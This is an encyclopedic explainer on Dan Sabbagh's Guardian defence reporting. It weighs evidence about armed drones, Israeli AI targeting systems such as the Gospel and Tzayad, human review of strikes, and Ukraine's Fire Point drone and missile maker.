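# Dan Sabbagh's Guardian reporting on military AI, drones and autonomous weapons

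## Who Dan Sabbagh is and what his reporting covers

Dan Sabbagh (born 1971) is a British journalist and the defence and security editor of The Guardian, a London daily newspaper. He reports on wars, armed forces, intelligence agencies, military budgets, and the military use of drones and artificial intelligence (AI). His subjects include software that recommended targets to the Israeli army, the drones Russia and Ukraine use against each other, and British and Nato plans to give machines a larger role in combat. This account is based on other people's descriptions of his articles, and on the documents and events behind them.

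### Career

Sabbagh's early jobs were in technology and business journalism, as a senior reporter on the magazine Computing and a City (finance) reporter at The Daily Telegraph. He then went to The Times as telecoms correspondent and later became its media editor. He resigned in 2009 and set up a media news website, Beehive City, with two former Times colleagues. A short TV Newsroom biography, written when he was already an associate editor of The Guardian, still lists the media industry as his specialism. He was also a Labour councillor in the London borough of Lambeth from 1999 to 2006, and in 2010 he was media adviser to Oona King in her unsuccessful bid to become Labour's candidate for mayor of London.

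Sabbagh joined The Guardian in November 2010 as head of media and technology. According to InPublishing's *Guardian announces new editorial appointments*, he was national news editor from 2013 to 2017, so he ran the paper's home coverage through the Scottish independence referendum, the Brexit referendum and two general elections. He then returned to reporting as an associate editor covering politics from Westminster.

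Sabbagh must have moved to defence after 2018, most likely in 2019, so the usual date of January 2018 is wrong. According to the trade magazine Press Gazette, he went to the defence post directly from the Westminster job, and he was still in Westminster, covering the Brexit negotiations, throughout 2018. He came to defence from covering telecoms, media and politics, not from the specialist defence press.

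### A general defence reporter

AI is a small part of Dan Sabbagh's reporting. *Dan Sabbagh*, a profile in an online directory of journalists, lists nearly forty Guardian items from June to August 2026. About a dozen are live blogs, which many reporters contribute to, and one item, about a documentary on the American broadcaster Amy Goodman, may not be his, but the list gives a fair idea of his range. Only one item, a July article on Tzayad, deals mainly with software for finding targets. Tzayad is the network through which the Israeli army shares positions, reported enemy locations and orders.

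Defence spending gets far more space. In June 2026 the British government published its Defence Investment Plan, which sets out what military equipment it will fund. Young and Piper (2026), in *UK’s Starmer unveils $20 billion defense boost in long-delayed investment plan*, reported that the plan raised annual defence spending by 5% but still fell short of the £28 billion that defence chiefs wanted. Part of the money goes to nuclear weapons, including a new warhead, Astraea, which the Atomic Weapons Establishment has been developing since 2020, according to Höller (2026), in *UK ratchets up nuclear spending, with new warhead and delivery planes*. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, by Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group that tracks military drones, records that since the start of the summer the defence secretary, John Healey, has resigned, Wes Streeting has replaced Healey's successor,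 Dan Jarvis, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, has fallen.

Several items on the list cover the fighting between the United States and Iran, which spread to the shipping route through the Strait of Hormuz. *Iran war exposes the limits of US military mass*, from the defence trade publisher Shephard, treats the same conflict as a problem for air defence planners. Other items concern the Nato summit in Ankara, an informant of the security service MI5, and Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of long-range drones and missiles. His older AI reporting includes a story about "robot soldiers" in the British army and coverage of the Gospel, Israeli software that recommends bombing targets.

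### The 2019 survey of armed drones

The Guardian's November 2019 survey of armed drones is a good starting point because the subject was still small enough to survey. *Killer drones* (2019), a note by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, records the article's title, a double question about how many killer drones there are and who they target. The note credits the newspaper but names no author, so the survey is included here as The Guardian's work on Sabbagh's subject, though he may not have written it.

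The Guardian describes drones that can stay over a conflict zone for about 16 to 20 hours while pilots on the ground take turns at the controls. In theory, they can hit something the size of a window pane. This description fits large drones such as the American Reaper. Justin Bronk, a RUSI analyst, told the paper that "drones are five to six times more efficient than conventional air missions".

Bronk's claim about efficiency is easy to believe if he meant hours spent over the target, since a fighter jet cannot stay up for most of a day without repeated refuelling. But Reapers look less efficient than crewed jets when measured by strikes per flight. Holland Michel (2020), in *Unarmed and Dangerous*, cites figures for the Royal Air Force over Iraq and Syria between October 2014 and December 2018. Its Reapers, whose crews spend most of their time watching, flew 2,423 missions and carried out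 398 strikes, roughly one for every six missions. Its crewed jets struck in 1,238 of 2,979 missions, or about two in five.

Holland Michel draws the wider conclusion from this that unarmed drones, which a survey of armed drones leaves out, can do far more damage than armed ones. This counts against the whole framing of "killer drones". In August 2014 a small, unarmed camera drone appeared over a Ukrainian convoy and showed gunners where to aim. Their artillery fire destroyed more than 200 vehicles, but the episode did not make headlines around the world. In the same month an American drone fired at most four missiles at a house in Pakistan, killing five people, and the large international news organisations all reported it.

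The number of states with armed drones in 2019 depends on what counts as having them. *The Drone Databook* (Gettinger, 2019), a study of open sources for Bard College, found 95 countries with military drones of any kind, about 58% more than ten years earlier. Eighty-five of them flew drones weighing less than 150 kilograms, which typically stay up for one to three hours and mostly carry no weapons. Only 31 flew drones of more than 600 kilograms, the class that includes the Reaper. At least ten countries had used drones for air strikes: Azerbaijan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Nigeria, Pakistan, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 30 had bought, or were buying, drones capable of air strikes. Working from the same research, Holland Michel could confirm only 12 countries with armed drones in service. *Drone Databook Update* (Gettinger, 2020) reported that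 the number of countries with military drones of any kind had risen to 102 by March 2020.

Drone Wars UK used a different method and counted slightly more countries with armed drones. It listed three in 2013 (the United States, Britain and Israel) and nine more by May 2018, figures repeated in Geographical Imaginations' *Drone Wars* (2018). In June 2019, Drone Wars UK (2019) added Jordan, Ukraine, Algeria and Qatar, bringing the total to 16. These numbers are imprecise. Jordan, for example, was added just as it was trying to sell its armed drones, Chinese CH-4Bs that could not exchange data with the rest of its equipment.

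A reasonable estimate for November 2019 is that a dozen states had armed drones on a strict test and about sixteen on a looser one, and that about ten had fired weapons from them. These figures went out of date almost at once. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation Update, January 2020* (2020) reported that Indonesia had acquired Chinese drones and that France had carried out its first drone strike, in Mali on 23 December, two days after completing its first test launch.

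It is harder to say who the targets were. By mid-2019 Turkey was among the heaviest users of drones, mostly against Kurdish militants in its own south-east and across the border in Syria and Iraq. Turkish officials said that drones had helped kill more than 1,000 militants in a single operation in early 2018, while opponents of the government said that some strikes had hit civilians. Nobody outside the Turkish forces could check either claim, but Drone Wars UK doubted the official figures because strikes on that scale would have needed drones in action every day.

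The list has since more than tripled. Drone Wars UK's *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* puts the number of operators at 20 at the start of 2021, 43 at the end of 2023 and 54 in November 2026. MALE stands for medium-altitude, long-endurance, the category of the Reaper and its Turkish rival, the Bayraktar TB2. Most new operators bought from China up to 2018, but Turkey has since become the main exporter. Seventeen African states now fly these aircraft, and human rights groups and local media have documented serious civilian casualties caused by the drones of eleven of them. The Guardian used the data for a new article.

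Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) explains that the count covers large, reusable aircraft and leaves out one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit. This limit matters more now than it did in 2019. Russia and Ukraine both rely heavily on one-way drones, so taking "54 states" as the number with armed drones of any kind would be badly misleading.

### Drones, targeting software and autonomous weapons

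The word "drone" causes much confusion. In Yemen, according to E-International Relations' *The “Drone” Lexicon*, it can mean an American Reaper, a Chinese Wing Loong II or a small quadcopter that anyone can buy. "Killer drone" is worse, because it suggests that the machine decides whom to kill. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, calls the phrase populist and connects it with fears about increasingly automated weapons. A drone is an aircraft, boat or vehicle with no crew aboard, steered remotely by a person or by onboard software. The definition doesn't specify whether it carries a weapon or who picks the target.

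Suppose that an army wants to destroy lorries carrying ammunition, and that one such lorry is on a road behind the front.

A pilot at a distant base watches the lorry through a Reaper's camera. She studies it for an hour, concludes that it is carrying shells, gets permission and fires a missile. The Reaper is a remotely piloted drone. Software may keep the aircraft level and hold the camera steady, but people found the target and decided to attack it.

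The same lorry could also be destroyed without a drone. Software at a headquarters compares satellite pictures, intercepted calls and earlier sightings, and adds the lorry to a list of suggested targets. An officer reads the entry and approves it, and a crewed jet drops a bomb. This software is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions for people to approve. It carries no weapon, and the jet's pilot may never know that it was used.

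An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. For example, a soldier might launch a weapon towards a road and set it to attack military lorries. Its sensors detect a lorry that nobody on the soldier's side has seen, its software classes the lorry as military, and the weapon dives at it. An autonomous weapon can be a drone, a missile or a gun on a fixed mount.

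Armies and governments often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each attack before it happens. The Reaper pilot and the officer at headquarters both meet that test, but the soldier does not, because he approved only a type of target and an area, not the attack on this lorry.

News reports merge these cases partly because real systems combine them. A remotely piloted drone can collect the pictures that a decision-support system sorts, and a drone that needs a pilot may get software next year that picks targets. The rules also have gaps where these categories overlap. Holland Michel pointed out in 2020 that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons specifically exempted unarmed drones, so it did not cover a drone that found and identified targets by itself and passed them to the artillery.

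Predictions about autonomous weapons also often overlook practical problems. RUSI's *Are drone swarms the future of aerial warfare?* mentions another Guardian article, again unattributed, in which the RUSI analyst Jack Watling discussed swarms of drones that could pick out individuals and kill them. Watling thought armies might hold back, more because of cost than ethics, because the drones would have to recognise people, process the data, communicate with each other and navigate a city. Cost will deter armies less as prices fall.

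A human in the loop does not guarantee a sound decision either. In September 2016, American Reaper crews watched a base in Syria for two days and mistook the men there for Islamic State fighters. Jets then killed more than 60 Syrian soldiers in an attack where people made every choice. Holland Michel attributes the mistake to the false confidence that long hours of drone video can give commanders.

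Decision-support systems add the problem of speed, though their advocates see speed as an advantage. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* draws on a Bloomberg investigation into an attack on a school in Iran in 2026. Armed forces keep lists of possible targets, such as bases, airfields and munitions factories, and must recheck them before a war because buildings change their use. Officials told Bloomberg that planners had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, and that they finished in days work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

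## Israeli targeting systems in Gaza and Lebanon

Sabbagh has worked on two Guardian stories about Israeli targeting software. The first appeared on 1 December 2023, eight weeks into the war in Gaza, as "'The Gospel': how Israel uses AI to select bombing targets in Gaza". He wrote it with Harry Davies and Bethan McKernan, and the shared byline doesn't show who reported what. The second, from July 2026, is about Tzayad, the Israeli army's command-and-control system, which the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems supplies. The two systems do quite different jobs, but both stories deal with how carefully people check the systems' output.

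### The Gospel investigation

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence branch, developed the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a decision-support system. The army wanted such a system because its air force kept running out of targets. In 2019 the army set up a targets directorate, with a staff of hundreds, to build up a stock of targets before the next war. The Gospel won an innovation award in 2020.

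Much of what the public knows about the system comes from *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The investigation draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, some of whom had taken part in operations in Gaza, as well as Palestinian testimony and official Israeli statements. The title comes from a former officer, who said that the emphasis was "on quantity and not on quality".

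Davies, McKernan and Sabbagh reported that the Gospel recommended attacks on the private homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. They attributed this, one of their main claims, to people who had spoken to +972 and Local Call. The Guardian also quoted an official from earlier Gaza operations, who said that the army had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members. +972 quoted a security official, probably the same person, who made the same point. The Guardian's story is therefore not independent confirmation of +972's. It did add some material, including a senior military source's description of an algorithm that estimates how many civilians are still in a building and shows the result as green, yellow or red.

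### From intelligence data to an approved target

The Guardian reported that the army keeps the Gospel's exact inputs secret, but experts told its reporters that such systems usually draw on surveillance data such as drone footage, intercepted communications and records of people's movements. In *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, an article for the American broadcaster NPR, Brumfiel (2023) also listed satellite images, phone messages and seismic sensors as likely inputs.

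Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told NPR that other AI programs first collect and classify the data. The Gospel comes last and recommends a target to an analyst, who decides whether to pass it on. The target might be a fighter, a rocket launcher or a command post. Its file includes an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill, according to +972's sources. If a commander approves, the army can send the target to the air force, the navy or, through an app called Pillar of Fire, the phones of officers on the ground.

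The army says it wants a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and an analyst's before any strike. That would be a strong safeguard if the analyst worked from the raw intelligence without seeing the Gospel's recommendation, but a much weaker one if she saw it first. The army has not said which procedure it follows, or what happens when the two recommendations differ.

The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States, published a report on the 2021 fighting in Gaza. It found that the Israeli army had plenty of examples of targets to train its software on but had not kept the cases its analysts had rejected. Software trained this way may learn what a rocket launcher looks like without learning to tell it from a lorry carrying pipes. Blaise Misztal, the group's vice president for policy, told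 NPR in 2023 that he hoped the army had fixed this.

### How much faster is it?

Mimran gave NPR a rough estimate that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and its associated programs could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. By those figures, the software would be 50 to 120 times as fast.

This comparison probably overstates the software's effect, because Mimran counted the people involved in the old method but not the new one. If 200 of the directorate's staff worked on Gaza, ten times as many as in Mimran's group, each person would be 5 to 12 times as productive as before, which is a smaller gain but still a large one.

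Mimran's figure for the software also closely matches the results of one campaign. In May 2021 Israel fought for 11 days in Gaza and struck about 1,500 targets, about 200 of them from the Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, the army's chief of staff at the time, later gave a much higher rate. He told the Israeli news outlet Ynet that the "machine" had generated 100 new targets a day in that war, while the army had once produced 50 a year. That makes 1,100 targets in 11 days. Kochavi may have counted everything the directorate produced, including targets Israel did not attack.

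Both rates are too low to explain the bombing of 2023. By mid-December the military had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza in 68 days, or about 320 a day. The Gospel would have supplied about 5 or 6% of them at Mimran's rate and a little under a third at Kochavi's. Either the software had become much faster since 2021 or most targets came from elsewhere, such as the stock built up before the war and reports from troops. The Guardian's headline is right that Israel uses AI to select bombing targets, but Brumfiel could not establish how many of the Gospel's suggestions the army had acted on.

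### Precision and human control

The Israeli military publicised the Gospel on 2 November 2023, saying the system allowed precise attacks on infrastructure linked to Hamas with "minimal harm to those not involved". It also said an analyst reviews each recommendation. In its reply to +972, the military said that it follows international law and attacks only military targets, and that Hamas uses civilians as human shields.

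Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies military technology, asked how the claim of precision could fit with the devastation of Gaza. By mid-December the Gaza health ministry had counted more than 18,000 dead, and independent researchers estimated that one building in three was damaged or destroyed. Her objection is strong against the claim of minimal harm but weaker as evidence that the software chose the wrong targets, because people decided which kinds of target to bomb and how many civilians they were prepared to kill. Of the first 2,687 targets in the war, the army classed 1,329 as "power targets", a category that includes tower blocks, banks and universities. One of +972's sources described an order called "Collateral Damage 5", which allowed strikes on any target where the army expected to kill five civilians or fewer, so many civilians would die even if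 the system identified every target correctly.

The RUSI researcher Noah Sylvia doubted that the Gospel could do what people said it did. In RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, Sylvia wrote that it would need to take in many kinds of data, judge the reliability of each item, combine the data with existing records, produce a usable target and estimate the civilian deaths. A system that could do all this would be far ahead of any comparable system in service elsewhere. Sylvia also doubted that commanders would trust software that reportedly gave no reasons for its choices, and thought it more likely that software found patterns in the data and people created the targets.

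Sylvia was arguing from what seemed plausible, without inside knowledge of the system, and Kochavi's public account suggests otherwise. But Kochavi was praising a directorate created while he was chief of staff, and by "machine" he could easily have meant the whole organisation, including its people. Sylvia's doubts are a good reason not to treat the Gospel as an autonomous weapon, and +972's sources also said a person looked at each target before an attack.

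Nearly nine months into the war, Sylvia was more critical. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia concluded that the army had used its tools to speed up and expand targeting, not to make it more accurate. The number of strikes suggested that people were not fully creating each target, or at least not analysing it thoroughly. Sylvia had stressed in the first commentary that military lawyers had to sign off every target, even hundreds in a day, but now thought it unlikely that a lawyer had examined every strike rigorously. Sylvia suggested that legal advice might amount to checking the expected deaths against a fixed limit.

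Reports about another system, Lavender, contributed to this change of mind. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) distinguishes Lavender, which searches databases and gives a percentage likelihood that a person is a legitimate target, from the Gospel, which identifies fixed sites such as tunnels. But the Gospel also picked out moving targets in 2021. Six intelligence officers described Lavender to +972 and Local Call, which shared their testimony with The Guardian. Sabbagh is not credited with that investigation. The officers said that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 men, and that the army accepted an error rate of about 10%. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 men would have been wrongly marked. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

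### Tzayad and the 850,000 targets

The army introduced Tzayad, short for "digital ground army", more than two decades ago, long before the Gospel. According to Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn*, published during the 2026 war with Iran, it shows commanders the locations of Israeli forces and known enemy positions on a map on a computer, tablet or phone. A commander who spots a target can pass it directly to the air force, the navy or other attacking forces.

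The Gospel helps analysts decide what should count as a target, while Tzayad mainly shares a target's location with the people who need it. Suppose a rocket launcher is hidden in an orchard. The Gospel might combine a satellite picture with an intercepted call and suggest the orchard to an analyst at headquarters. With Tzayad, a soldier or a drone might see the launcher, and its position would then appear on the screens of everyone nearby, including those who could fire at it. One system could feed information to the other, and new AI features are making the distinction less clear.

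The July 2026 story covered Elbit's statement, at a military conference in London, that Tzayad had detected about 850,000 targets in Gaza and Lebanon between 7 October 2023 and the end of 2025. Over those 817 days, the average is about 1,040 a day, or one every 83 seconds. The fullest independent account of the story is Safa's *تقرير* (2026), an Arabic report by a Palestinian news agency. It does not name Sabbagh, but the journalist directory lists the story among his work. Safa also reports that Elbit officials described nearly a thousand targets a day in some periods of the war, which does not quite fit the total, since the average over the whole period is higher.

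Elbit said that the 850,000 figure reflected the amount of data the system handled, and not necessarily targets that Israel had attacked or destroyed. That explanation suits Elbit, but it is probably true. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, and 850,000 is about 28 times that number. Even with Hezbollah added, the total can't be a count of separate fighters. It must include many buildings, vehicles and other objects, repeated sightings of the same things, or mistakes. For example, the system might record three detections of one launcher if a drone sees it in the morning, a patrol reports it at noon and another drone finds it after it has moved. Elbit has not explained how it counts detections.

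It is also unclear how much of the total came from AI. Soldiers can enter enemy positions into the system themselves, and Ynet reported in 2026, after Elbit's count had ended, that the army was still upgrading the newest version, Tzayad 750, with advanced AI. Some of the earlier detections may well have come from automated analysis of drone video, but the figure does not show that AI picked 850,000 targets.

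Safa's headline made the number sound worse by saying Israel was "targeting" 850,000 sites, although its article includes Elbit's qualification. *Israeli command system identified 850,000 targets during Gaza and Lebanon wars* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, uses the more careful verb "identified" and attributes the claim to Elbit. Neither article provides a second source for the figure, which still rests on a supplier's sales presentation.

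### Does speed make human review meaningless?

Safa cites experts from The Guardian's story who doubted that any army could check so many targets individually. This argument is weak for the 850,000, because most entries on a shared map never become proposed attacks. A better measure is the number of proposed attacks per person available to review them.

In December 2023 the Israeli military said it was striking as many as 250 targets a day. If two analysts each spent an hour on every target, the checks would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A directorate with hundreds of staff could manage that, and even 1,040 targets a day would need only about 260 people. The number of targets alone therefore doesn't prove that the checks were superficial. But creating 250 targets a day at Mimran's old rate would take between 15,000 and 30,000 officers, so the analysts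 can't be repeating all the work that once went into a target. Most of the time they must be checking targets that have already been produced.

Testimony from people who did the work is much better evidence that the checks were too quick. A member of the targets directorate told +972 that "there is no time to delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. A former officer said the person checking a target before an attack did not need to spend long on it. In the Lavender investigation, one officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding only a stamp of approval. These sources were anonymous and spoke to the same group of journalists, and the military disputes much of what they said. Later criticism often relies on the same testimony. Suchman's 2024 critique of the Gospel, for example, is based on the +972 report. Still, the testimony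 is specific, and it fits what Mimran told NPR, that analysts under pressure may find it easier to "flow with the machine".

Elbit's own descriptions of the human role are hard to reconcile. Its website quotes a company representative as saying that "the machine will know what to recommend", but that a person makes the final decision. Elbit's blog post *Machines Can Think. The Soldier Still Decides*, published on 26 August 2026, seven weeks after the Tzayad story, goes further and rejects the idea that the human role shrinks into "a ceremonial approval button". It says a commander must still ask whether this is the right moment, whether the mission justifies the risk, what the system does not know and what has changed since the plan was made. The post doesn't mention Tzayad or the 850,000 figure. But Shuki Yehuda, Elbit's chief technology officer, had already told Ynet that, with Tzayad and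 a drone, the system detects an enemy lorry and tells the operator to decide whether to strike it, all in less than a minute.

A minute may be enough to recognise a lorry with a launcher on the back, but it's very unlikely to be enough to answer all four of the blog's questions or find out who lives in the building next to the lorry. The process the Israeli military has described for Lebanon is slower and leaves time for a second opinion if someone asks for one. According to This is Beirut's *Israeli Military Reveals ‘Active Horizon’ Rapid Targeting System*, intelligence reservists in the army's Northern Command find new targets during the fighting, and as little as 30 minutes can pass between identifying a target and striking it.

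The army now depends on this software to operate at its current scale. Israeli officials told Ynet that they could not have carried out so many strikes in Iran and Lebanon without combining people and machines. This dependence makes it hard for the army to check the software's work by having people redo it.

Experts also disagree about who is to blame when a check fails. Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told NPR that nobody could trace a bad recommendation in such complex systems to a particular fault or hold a particular person accountable for it. Sylvia blamed any inaccuracy on human choices alone. Sylvia's position is more convincing for the cases that +972 described, in which officers approved strikes knowing roughly how many civilians would die. Khlaaf's worry applies better when the software has misidentified someone and the analyst had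 no practical way of noticing.

The most useful missing figure is how often analysts reject a recommendation. In 2021 the army wasn't keeping the cases they rejected. A low rejection rate alone could mean either that the software is good or that the analysts approve everything. The army could tell which by adding known false targets to the queue and counting how many the analysts catch.

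## Drones and AI in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Sabbagh's July 2026 article "The Ukrainian startup taking the missile fight deep into Russia" is about Fire Point, an arms company founded after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Fire Point makes the FP-1 and FP-2 deep-strike drones, which fly one-way attacks on targets hundreds of kilometres behind the front. It also makes a cruise missile, the FP-5 Flamingo.

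Fire Point's chief executive, Iryna Terekh, told The Guardian that the company makes about 100 Flamingo missiles a month and "hundreds" of FP-1 and FP-2 drones a day, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Fire Point makes 'hundreds' of drones daily, company says*. The directory *Dan Sabbagh* runs the two figures together in its summary of the Guardian article, so a reader could take it to mean 100 Flamingos a day. Navot (2026), in *From a garage to deep inside Russia*, also reported about 100 missiles a month. These are the company's own claims, and the drone figure is much easier to believe than the missile figure.

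### Cheap materials and scattered factories

Fire Point's founders were new to the weapons business. One had produced films, another ran an IT business and Terekh had an architecture firm. They began work on the FP-1 in November 2022 with about a dozen people and roughly $2 million, and the drone flew its first combat mission in September 2023, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Fire Point's large missiles and contracts*.

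The company builds its drones from plywood, plastic and carbon fibre, which need little skilled labour. A rocket booster launches the FP-1. Terekh said that her staff had found part of the recipe for the booster's fuel on YouTube and that making it was "not much more complicated than mixing concrete", though far more dangerous. The Flamingo uses second-hand jet engines from Soviet-era training aircraft. An engine too worn for a training school can still run for the few hours of a one-way flight. Korshak (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s New Carbon Fiber Budget Missile Delivers Hits and Damage* that the company uses old bombs for the warhead.

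Terekh told The Guardian that Fire Point had 6,000 employees at 83 factories in Ukraine, an average of about 70 people per site. If a Russian missile destroyed a typical site, the company would lose little more than 1% of its workforce. Dispersal protects specialised suppliers less. The Warsaw research institute OSW (2026) cites Russian sources as saying that an attack on Kyiv in the summer of 2026 destroyed the Radionix plant, which makes electronics for the Flamingo.

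Terekh also counted a factory in Denmark, but it was not yet producing missile fuel. *Ukraine’s Flamingo missile maker’s new Danish plant delayed to 2027* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the first building had failed to meet safety requirements.

| Weapon | Maximum range in company documents | Range Terekh gave The Guardian | Maximum payload | Longest flight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP-1 | 2,700 km | more than 1,600 km | 60 kg | 18 hours | $55,000–75,000 |
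| FP-2 | 700 km | not given | 200 kg | 4 hours | not given |
| FP-5 Flamingo | 3,000 km | about 1,800 km | 1,150 kg | 4 hours | about $600,000 |

The company documents come from *Eurosatory 2026*, an article by Rozouvan (2026) for the defence publisher Janes. The other ranges and the costs come from The New Voice of Ukraine. Terekh's lower ranges are probably more realistic, since a drone carrying a full warhead has less room for fuel.

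Terekh told Rozouvan that the FP-1 and FP-2 made 5 to 20 strikes inside Russia every day and carried out about 60% of Ukraine's deep-strike missions. Using 112.ua's figure of 200 drones a day, that is 10 to 40 drones per strike, which is plausible if a "strike" means a group of drones sent at one target. According to Ukrainska Pravda's article, only a small proportion reach their targets, and their warheads are too small to destroy an arms factory. The drones still do damage because they come every day, forcing Russia to repair refineries and move air defences to protect them.

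At $55,000 each, 200 FP-1s a day would cost about $4 billion a year. Ukraine's budget can't cover that, so foreign governments pay for much of the production through the "Danish model", which funds weapons that Ukrainian companies build for the Ukrainian army.

### How many Flamingos hit their targets?

Fire Point has overstated its output before. It once claimed to make 100 FP-1s and one Flamingo a day, but when journalists challenged the figure, Terekh said it was the firm's "capacity", according to the Kyiv Independent's *What's the corruption controversy around drone maker Fire Point?* The figure of 100 Flamingos a month also looks overstated. On 27 July 2026, the day of Terekh's Guardian interview, her co-owner Denys Shtilerman gave a lower figure of three missiles a day, or about 90 a month, as a target for the end of the year, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukrainian missile-maker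 Fire Point targets 90 long-range missiles a month* (2026).

Known launches are far fewer than either number would allow. Ukrainian analysts compared launch videos and military reports with satellite pictures and had found 23 launches and two clear hits by the spring of 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Where is Flamingo?* (2026). By late June the count was 39 launches and six hits, three of them on one arms plant in Volgograd (Konyk, 2026, *Number of confirmed Flamingo missile hits rises to six, says OSINT analyst*). *How good is Ukraine's Flamingo missile?* (Katola, 2026) put the total in November at 53 launches and 12 hits.

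Subtraction would give six hits from the last 14 missiles, which conflicts with another tracker's count. AMK Mapping counted 11 launches between 1 July and early August alone and thought Russia had shot down ten of them. At most one of those 11 could have hit, which would leave three missiles to account for the other five hits, so the two counts must be based on different methods or omit different launches. The analyst behind the June figures also warned that the results of most launches never become public. Low counts therefore can't prove that the factories are idle, although Hoffmann, in *Чи починає крилата ракета FP-5 "Фламінго" демонструвати результат?*, also found a gap between claimed and real production, a limited supply of engines and poor accuracy.

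Euromaidan Press' *Russia has figured out how to stop Ukraine’s most powerful missile* attributes Russia's improvement in July to A-50U radar planes, which patrol the likely flight paths and direct missile batteries on the ground. A radar on a 20-metre mast can't detect a missile flying at 50 metres until it is about 48 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it. At the Flamingo's top speed, that gives the crew three minutes. A radar at 9,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile from about 420 kilometres, or 26 minutes, away. Russia has at most five of these planes left and can't build more.

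Even with such losses, the Flamingo may be good value. If 12 of 53 missiles hit, each hit cost about $2.7 million, less than the $3.5 million that The New Voice of Ukraine quotes for one American Tomahawk. At the rate of one hit in 11 that AMK Mapping counted in July, the cost per hit rises to $6.6 million.

### Who owns Fire Point?

The doubts about Fire Point's contracts centre on Timur Mindich, a businessman close to President Volodymyr Zelensky and a suspect in a $100 million corruption case at the state nuclear company. In April 2026 Ukrainian media published recordings, allegedly made by the country's anti-corruption bureau, in which Mindich complained to Rustem Umerov, then defence minister, that Fire Point was short of money, and the two discussed selling a third of the company. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Mindich linked to Fire Point, firm may lose right to supply AFU* (2026),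 an anti-corruption council attached to the defence ministry concluded that Mindich owned all or part of the company and that Fire Point could lose the right to supply the army. The council called for partial nationalisation to maintain the supply of drones.

Fire Point denies that Mindich owns any of it. Shtilerman, the official owner, called the story a "blatant lie" and asked the bureau to say whether the recordings were genuine. He had said earlier that Mindich wanted to buy a share but that they could not agree. When Ukrainska Pravda asked Terekh if Mindich had lobbied for the company, he replied, "Many people helped make this work, and Mindich may have been among them."

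In the recordings Umerov mentions a budget of 311 billion hryvnias, about $7 billion, for Fire Point's products. That would pay for about 127,000 FP-1s, or 21 months of production at 200 a day. The company says it did not receive this sum from the defence ministry. Critics also point out that an FP-1 costs $55,000, while a comparable Russian drone, the Shahed, costs $35,000. Yuriy Gudymenko, who heads the anti-corruption council, thought the comparison misleading because the two economies differ and fewer Shaheds get through. He said nobody had proved the prices were inflated.

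The anti-corruption bureau is examining Fire Point's contracts from August 2023 to November 2024 as part of an inquiry into six manufacturers. By mid-May 2026 it had not named any of the company's managers or founders as a suspect, according to dev.ua (2026). The recordings, if real, are strong evidence that Mindich negotiated for Fire Point but weaker evidence that he owned it. They don't establish whether the army paid too much. Maryna Bezrukova, who used to run the state agency that buys Ukraine's weapons, called the company a dependable supplier that delivered on time.

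### The August raid and Russia's interception figures

In August 2026 Sabbagh covered one of Ukraine's largest drone attacks of the war. Russian authorities said they had intercepted 1,478 drones, though experts cautioned in the article that this number might be inflated. The authorities also said that at least six people had died. The attack badly damaged a warehouse of the online retailer Wildberries near Podolsk, south of Moscow, and Ukraine said it had also hit a rocket-fuel factory.

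Interception figures call for caution because they come from the people responsible for intercepting the drones, and outsiders have no wreckage to count. The figures also don't include the number of drones launched, so nobody can use them alone to work out what share got through. A drone can count as intercepted if jamming sends it off course and it crashes in a field, or if gunners hit it just above a warehouse and it falls through the roof.

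The figure isn't absurd, however. Fire Point alone could build 1,478 drones in about a week at 200 a day, and other Ukrainian companies make long-range drones too. Even if Russia reported twice the true number, Ukraine still sent more than 700. The damaged warehouse is better evidence of what Ukraine can do than the Russian count.

### Russian drone flights over Europe

In July 2026, Sabbagh reported on a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that linked 144 drone incidents outside Ukraine to Russian operations over about 18 months from late 2024. Many were near nuclear sites and military bases. The institute attributed the campaign to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and said the aims were to study nuclear sites, map supply routes and unsettle the public.

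According to the study, Russia launched and recovered the drones from ships of its "shadow fleet", the vessels it uses to evade sanctions. The article names one ship, the Hav Dolphin, as repeatedly implicated. Launching from ships would explain how drones appeared over Ireland soon after a visit by Ukraine's president, since small drones could not have flown there from Russia. The flights became less frequent in 2026 after European navies began seizing such ships, which fits the institute's explanation, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. Individual cases are hard to check because governments are reluctant to blame Russia publicly.

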